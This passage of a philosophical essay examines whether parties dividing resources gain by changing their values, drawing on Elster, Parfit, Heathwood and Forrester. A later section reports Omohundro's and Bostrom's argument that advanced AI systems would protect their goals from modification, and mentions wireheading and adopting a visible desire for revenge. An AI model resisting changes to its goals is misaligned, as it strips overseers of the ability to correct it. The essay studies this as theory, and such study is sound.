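| Keep their values and agree to make consensium | 0.001 | – |
| Each comes to care only about simulations in their own galaxy | 0.000001 | 1 |
| All come to want only consensium | 0.001 | 1 |

Specialization and convergence do equally well judged by the adopted values, but convergence does a thousand times better judged by the original ones. People who now want consensium will also make it without any agreement.

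By the original values, taking separate regions is better than devoting all the resources to a shared good if it gives each system a larger fraction of its ideal value. In Nardo's example, separate regions give each side 99% of its ideal value, so a shared good would have to be worth more than that to each side. When *n* systems want the same resources for private purposes, separate regions give each only 1/*n*. With two systems, a shared good is then better if each values it more than half as much as its private good. With a million systems, it only has to be worth more than a millionth as much. Convergence therefore suits large groups with similar tastes in resources, and specialization suits groups that want different regions.

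The two policies can also work together. Forethought's larger example has 10 billion people and $100 trillion, and everyone values basic goods, simulations of themselves and consensium. To each person, a dollar of consensium is worth a five-billionth as much as a dollar of simulations. The table shows how people spend the money.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
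| One ruler | $400 | almost everything | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone coordinates, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into consensium, making it twice as good a buy as simulations. Each person keeps $100 for basic goods and puts the rest into consensium, which raises their score under Forethought's utility formula from 260 to 505. With fewer than 5 billion people, nobody would gain by giving up simulations, which is why Forethought favors spreading power widely.

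### Free riding by changing values

Everyone would rather have others produce the shared good. In the galaxy example, someone who goes back to simulations while everyone else makes consensium gets 1,000.999 instead of 1,000. The other 999,999 people lose 0.001 each, about 1,000 in total.

Someone could free-ride by changing their values. Forethought describes people who expect an organizer to offer a deal and make themselves stop caring about consensium beforehand. The organizer would leave them out because they would refuse to contribute, yet they would still benefit, by their original values, from what the others funded. If everyone did this, there would be no deal. Losing interest in what rivals want is a concession to them in the equal-budget market, but here it is a way to gain at their expense. One therefore can't tell whether such a change is cooperative without knowing whether the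 good is shared.

An organizer could promise in advance to offer the deal only if everyone who had ever cared about consensium took part. Anyone who stopped caring would then prevent the deal and be worse off by their original values. But the organizer would have to check the history of everyone's values, and people might rush to change theirs before the organizer made the promise.

Forethought also models contracts that take effect only if 90% of people sign. Signing is worthwhile only for someone whose signature is likely to be decisive. With 1,000 people who value a dollar of consensium at one cent of simulations, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it at a thousandth of a cent, each signer would get $900 of benefit for $1 if the contract succeeded, but the chance of that is only about 0.001%. Forethought therefore prefers taxes, even though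 taxes also make people pay for goods they don't value.

The case for convergence also depends on people responding to such bargains. People today rarely give much more to charity when they learn that it does far more good than they thought. If they spend the same fraction of their money on shared goods however much good it does, coordination won't lead them to spend a larger one. And the shared good might be worthless or harmful by an outsider's values, for instance if people agreed to punish wrongdoers excessively.

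People may also converge in smaller groups. In Forethought's example, a tenth of the world's 10 billion people share a nation and a nationalist outlook, valuing a unit of national benefit at 0.01 and a unit of consensium at 0.0001. If each person contributes one unit, pooling with the billion nationalists is worth 10 million to each of them, while pooling with everyone is worth only 1 million. If everyone belonged to one of ten such nations, pooling everything would leave them with a tenth of what they could get separately. But if each nation wanted a different region and could get everything it valued there, its members would be up to ten times better off.

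## Whether satisfying an adopted value counts as a gain

Suppose two value systems each spread their value evenly over a field, and each holds half of the field. Each share is worth 0.5 to its owner. Then each system comes to value only the half it already holds. By the adopted values, each share is now worth 1 to its owner. The product of the two has risen from 0.25 to 1, and the maximum total value M has doubled from 1 to 2, although neither system has gained any land.

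Under any division that gives every system something, each system's share can be worth 1 to it if it comes to want only what it has. If system 1 held 99% of the field and system 2 held the rest, both could still reach 1. In the standard example, someone could give A to system 2 and B to system 1, so that system 1's share was worth 0.1 and system 2's was worth 0.6. If each then came to want only its own share, the division would be envy-free and efficient, and the equal-budget market would leave it unchanged. Smaller changes in values produce proportionally smaller gains. If each system in the field moved 0.1 of its value from the other's half to its own, both would go from 0.5 to 0.6.

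When the parties to a division of resources adopt new values, a higher score by those values doesn't by itself show that the division improved. The parties can always raise that score to its maximum by coming to want what they already have.

Philosophers face the same problem in theories of what is good for a single person. Desire satisfactionism is the view that a person's life goes better the more of their desires come true. In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) imagines a machine that alters people's brains so that they want everything that actually happens. Its users get what they want, so desire satisfactionism implies that people should use it. Forrester thinks the users would be pitiable, because they would approve of every injustice and never try to change anything.

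Scoring by the original desires also has a problem. Once you drop a desire, you stop working to fulfill it, so nearly any change looks like a mistake when judged by that desire. *The Desire Machine* points out that we would then have to say people should never have abandoned their childhood desires.

### Scoring both divisions by the same values

Part of the trouble comes from scoring the old share by the old values and the new share by the new ones. One can instead apply one valuation to both shares, as the table does for one system that changes its values.

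| Change | Old share, original values | New share, original values | Old share, adopted values | New share, adopted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each system comes to want only the half of the field it holds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| System 2 in the standard example lowers its value for A from 0.6 to 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.917 | 0.9 |
| Two indifferent systems, each holding half of A and half of B, come to want different regions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

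In the field, neither valuation shows a gain, because nothing changed hands. In the standard example, system 2's apparent gain, from 0.5 to 0.9, becomes a small loss, because it gave up a sixth of A and got nothing in return. Under any valuation, a share is worth at least as much as a smaller share within it, unless the extra part is unwelcome, so no change of values could make this exchange a gain for system 2.

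The sum of the two systems' shares rises from 1.25 to 1.8 if each share is scored by the values its owner holds at the time. About 0.42 of that rise comes from system 2 revaluing what it already had. The other 0.13 comes from moving the sixth of A to system 1. That sixth is worth 0.15 to system 1 and about 0.02 to system 2 by its adopted values.

The indifferent systems gain by their adopted values, since each trades away the region it no longer wants. But they could also have scored 1 without trading, if each had come to want only the parts of A and B it already held. Even with a single valuation, the score by the adopted values shows only that the trade suited those values, and gives no reason to prefer them to others.

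The contest over two regions passes a stricter test, because peace was a gain by both the original and the adopted values. By its original values, each system could expect 0.25 from fighting and got 0.5 after the mutual shift. By its adopted values, each would have gotten 0 from fighting, because its spending on both regions equaled the value of its chance at the one it kept.

### Counting present desires, whatever their origin

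One reply is to accept the objection. If each system in the field now has everything it wants, perhaps both really are better off.

Heathwood defends a view of this kind in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, where he distinguishes two ways to compare possible lives. The Same-World approach scores each life by the desires the person would have in it, while the Actual-World approach scores every life by the desires the person actually has.

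Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. If you accept, you can never see your present friends or family again. A "complacency pill" would gradually make you want the new life and stop missing the old one, and more of your desires would come true than if you had refused. The Same-World approach, which judges each life by the desires you would have in it, implies that the new life is better for you. Heathwood accepts this, though he wouldn't take the offer himself. He thinks refusing need not be irrational, because a person may have aims other than their own good, but he leaves open what would justify the refusal.

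His main argument is that the Actual-World approach does worse. Someone who has never wanted to try an unfamiliar cuisine might love it after one meal. But if we judge by the desires they have when they never try it, their usual dull dinner is better. The approach's verdicts also depend on what you choose. If you refuse the billionaire's offer, the new life would have been worse for you, but if you accept, it is better than the one you left.

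Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gives the example of choosing between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. You might be glad of your choice either way, so being glad afterward is poor evidence that you chose right. For the same reason, a system's satisfaction with its adopted values is weak evidence that adopting them was a gain.

Heathwood's view is about what is good for a person, but many value systems are about something else. Suppose a group wants to rescue 100 animals and can rescue only 50. If its members come to care only about those 50, they may feel better, but the other 50 animals are no better off. A moral view like this aims at a state of the world, which its holders don't bring about by becoming easier to satisfy. Counting present desires regardless of their origin is more plausible for tastes in food or entertainment.

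Even someone who judges the change by the original values should use the adopted values for some later decisions. Once system 2 cares mostly about B, taking B away would deprive it of 0.9 by its new values. Someone who knows the change is coming and can't prevent it would also help system 2 by saving B for it. The dispute is about whether the change itself was a benefit.

### The fox and the Stoic

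In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a fox nearly dying of hunger can't reach some ripe grapes, so he declares them too green. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, uses the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. In the chapter of the same name, he asks why a just society should go by people's wants if their lack of options has already shaped those wants. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from grapes he thinks are sour, even though the fox thinks so only because he expects to go without them.

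The same thing can happen in a division. Suppose system 1 keeps system 2 out of A by force until system 2 no longer cares about A. If the two then divide everything fairly by their current values, each gets a region worth 0.9 to it, and these figures don't reflect the effect of the earlier exclusion. By system 2's original values, its share is worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 that Nash-welfare division would have given it without the force.

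Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately shape their own character. As Richard Holton explains in a preface to the 2016 edition, a Stoic or a Buddhist may want to have desires that fit the world, and can rationally work toward having them. The fox has no such wish, and his desires change through a process he neither chose nor noticed. Two systems that agree to stop wanting each other's regions because both prefer peace are closer to the Stoic.

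This distinction depends on a value's history, which the valuation doesn't include. It is also hard to tell a choice from a response to pressure. When the two systems in the standard example fight over both regions, system 2 can expect 0.352. If it gives up A and system 1 gives up B, it gets 0.4, so it would endorse that shift beforehand by its original values. But a shift that lost it a tenth of its value compared with a fair division would also give it 0.4. A system may therefore freely choose a change it would never have considered if its rival had not been ready to fight.

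Later philosophers have defended many adaptive preferences as fully rational. People reasonably form tastes and ambitions in light of what is open to them, and a preference formed this way may still be worth acting on. On one such defense, the test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. This would rule out the preference of a fox who would be embarrassed to learn why he had stopped wanting the grapes. But it is hard to say how much reflection is enough. People can reflect and still endorse inconsistent preferences, and requiring full knowledge of every alternative would be too demanding. Being excluded from something for a long time might also change the standards people use when they reflect.

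Another proposal would allow only changes that make a person's desires fit together better. The desire machine would fail this test because it replaces so many desires at once. Forrester objects that growing up would fail it too, because it changes people's desires too much to count as making the ones they had at five fit together better. Coherence is also easy to achieve. Someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, and so is a system that wants only the half of a field it already has.

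Forrester prefers to say that desires, like fear, can be more or less fitting. It is fitting for a mouse to fear a cat and for a dog to want dog food, but it isn't fitting for the dog's owner to want dog food. The more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction adds to well-being. This would explain why someone who wants every injustice that occurs is no better off when those desires are satisfied. But to apply this view to a division, the parties would need to agree on which regions are worth wanting, and parties with rival value systems often disagree about that.

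Deliberate changes may also be hard to carry out. Elster came to think that one of his earlier books had been too optimistic about how far people can choose their own character. Some states come about only as by-products of doing something else. Trying to be natural makes people less natural, and most insomniacs can't fall asleep by trying. A human group that decides to stop caring about A might say it has stopped but still care.

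### Wanting to want something

People can also have desires about which desires to have. Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you would always have one at hand. You would prefer not to be addicted, but that preference would be weaker than your daily craving. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, weighted by strength, the addiction would make your life go better. Parfit finds this implausible.

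Parfit rejects the obvious fix of ignoring desires that a person would rather not have. A person in agony would rather not have their intense desire for the pain to stop, and if that desire didn't count, great pain couldn't be bad for them. He suggests counting only global preferences, which are about one's life, or part of it, as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you would prefer a life without the addiction, so on this view the injection doesn't benefit you.

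Heathwood doubts that the drug case shows this. By Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if someone strongly wants it while having it, so the injections couldn't be neutral. If they are pleasant and do no harm, the drug resembles a food that you come to crave and can eat every day. Heathwood compares the wish not to be addicted with an aversion to innocent pleasures acquired from a strict religious upbringing. He sees no reason why such an aversion should outweigh stronger daily desires.

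This leaves room for disagreement about how much weight higher-order desires should have, but it doesn't make them irrelevant. One group that cares about A may also want to keep caring about it, while another may regret how fiercely it wants A and hope to become more generous. Both could assign A a value of 0.6, but by specializing, the first would lose something that this valuation leaves out, and the second would gain something.

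Higher-order desires can't always justify scoring outcomes by the adopted values. Someone whose values have changed may be glad of the change, while their earlier self would have opposed it. Parfit's addiction example is easy partly because you would dislike the addiction both before and after acquiring it. When the earlier and later preferences about a change conflict, asking what the system wants to want raises the same question of which values to use.

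*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues that the original preferences should take priority in such cases. It adapts Richard Arneson's example of a pill that would remove his love for his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and replace it with desires that are easier to satisfy. If Arneson refuses the pill, the new desires never exist, so he neglects nobody by ignoring them. If he takes it against his wishes, he frustrates his existing attachments. The essay recommends "preference-affecting" views, on which it is good to satisfy preferences but neutral to create satisfied ones. On such a view, the two systems in the field have gained nothing by satisfying the values they adopted.

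A view that counts frustrated desires as bad and satisfied ones as neutral would give a different answer. Both systems would be better off by that view, because their frustration disappears when they stop wanting each other's halves.

### Why an agent would keep its values

An agent can judge a possible change only by the values it has at the time. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that this will lead almost all advanced AI systems to protect their utility functions, the formal statements of their goals, from modification. Bostrom (2012) calls this tendency goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to keep them. It will change its subgoals freely as it learns more, because they are only means to its final goals.

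Bostrom thinks that, for software, keeping final goals may matter more than survival. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine has little reason to care about any particular body and more reason to care whether its successors will pursue the same goals.

This is why the trick in the field wouldn't tempt such an agent. Wanting only its own half would bring it no more land, so it would gain nothing by its original values. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about wireheading, in which an AI system gives itself a high score by tampering with whatever measures its progress. They argue that if a system does this, we were mistaken about its goal, which was the high score all along.

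Even a system that is indifferent to a value change today may have a reason to resist it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the other system will one day abandon its half of the field. A system that still wants the whole field would take the abandoned half, so its expected share is 0.6 by its original values. A system that wanted only its own half would leave the rest unused and stay at 0.5. The change can therefore leave the system worse off later by its original values, unless the division is final or the system keeps a little interest in the whole field.

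Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might still change its final goals:

- *Other agents can see its goals.* It may miss good deals if nobody trusts it to keep a bargain, so it could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others check. Omohundro gives a harsher example, which Miller and colleagues quote. An agent might add a visible desire for costly revenge in order to deter attacks.
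- *Others care what its goals are.* It may change to please them or to frustrate them.
- *It cares what its goals are.* For instance, it may want to become an agent that acts out of compassion.
- *Some of its goals are expensive to store or process.* It may drop a goal that is very unlikely ever to make a difference.

The first exception covers the mutual shift that prevents a fight, because a rival that sees the change stops fighting. The fourth could apply to a system that still values a region it will almost certainly never reach. In both cases, the reason for the change comes from the original values, so one can use them to check whether the change was worthwhile.

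The third exception is different because having the new value is part of what the agent originally wanted. Bostrom compares this to deciding to have a child. People who do so may not like children much, but they expect to love their own child for its own sake, and they may want to become people who do. Judging the decision only by how much time and money they had for their earlier interests would leave out one of their original aims.

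### Indifference, attachment and successors

Whether to score an outcome by original or adopted values depends partly on what the original values were about. A system may care how much land it has but not which land. If its share stays the same size, as can happen under Nash-welfare division, specializing loses it nothing by its original values. Either way of scoring is then acceptable. The original values can be used to check that nobody lost anything, and the adopted ones to decide who should get which region. The gain by adopted values is real if present desires matter regardless of their origin, and harmless otherwise.

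When a system is attached to a particular place or person, the outcome should be scored by its original values. Someone who loves their spouse wants to be with that person, not just in a satisfying marriage, and a copy of a sacred site won't satisfy people who revere the original. John Rawls objected to theories that treat people as "bare persons," who would give up any attachment or loyalty for a more satisfying life. When a system gives up a region it was attached to, scoring the result by its adopted values shows how well it will live with the result, but not how much it gave up.

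Some desires can lapse without loss. You may want coffee tomorrow only if you still want it then. Other desires don't depend on their own persistence, as in Parfit's example, noted by Heathwood, of meeting a sick stranger on a train and hoping that the stranger recovers. You want the stranger to recover whether or not you keep thinking about them. The adopted score suits the first kind of desire, but moral and religious values are usually of the second kind.

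Creating successors with convenient values raises a separate question, because nobody's existing desires change. Suppose that system 2 in the standard example is a generation of founders whose descendants grow up valuing A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. The descendants inherit the founders' claim and divide the stock with system 1. They get B, which is worth 0.9 to them, and they never preferred A. Only their own values determine how well they are doing. If the founders cared about what would happen after their deaths, their values also matter, and by those values the result is worth 0.4. If they cared only about their own lifetimes, the result is no loss to them.

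The successors' satisfaction doesn't automatically add to the joint surplus. Suppose the founders remain and all three parties, including the successors, have equal budgets. The equal-budget market then gives system 1 a share worth 0.5, the founders a share worth 0.333, and the successors a share worth 0.75. The sum rises from 1.25 to about 1.58, but both original parties lose a third of what they had. Anyone could raise the sum by creating more parties that are easy to please.

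Whether that counts as an improvement depends on whether creating satisfied beings is good in itself. Person-affecting views in population ethics favor making people happy but are neutral about creating happy people, so on these views the successors' 0.75 can't make up for the existing parties' losses. A view that aims for the greatest total satisfaction could count the 0.75 toward making up for them. But *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* points out that such a view would also, in principle, permit killing people and replacing them with others who were better off, just as it would permit replacing Arneson's attachments.
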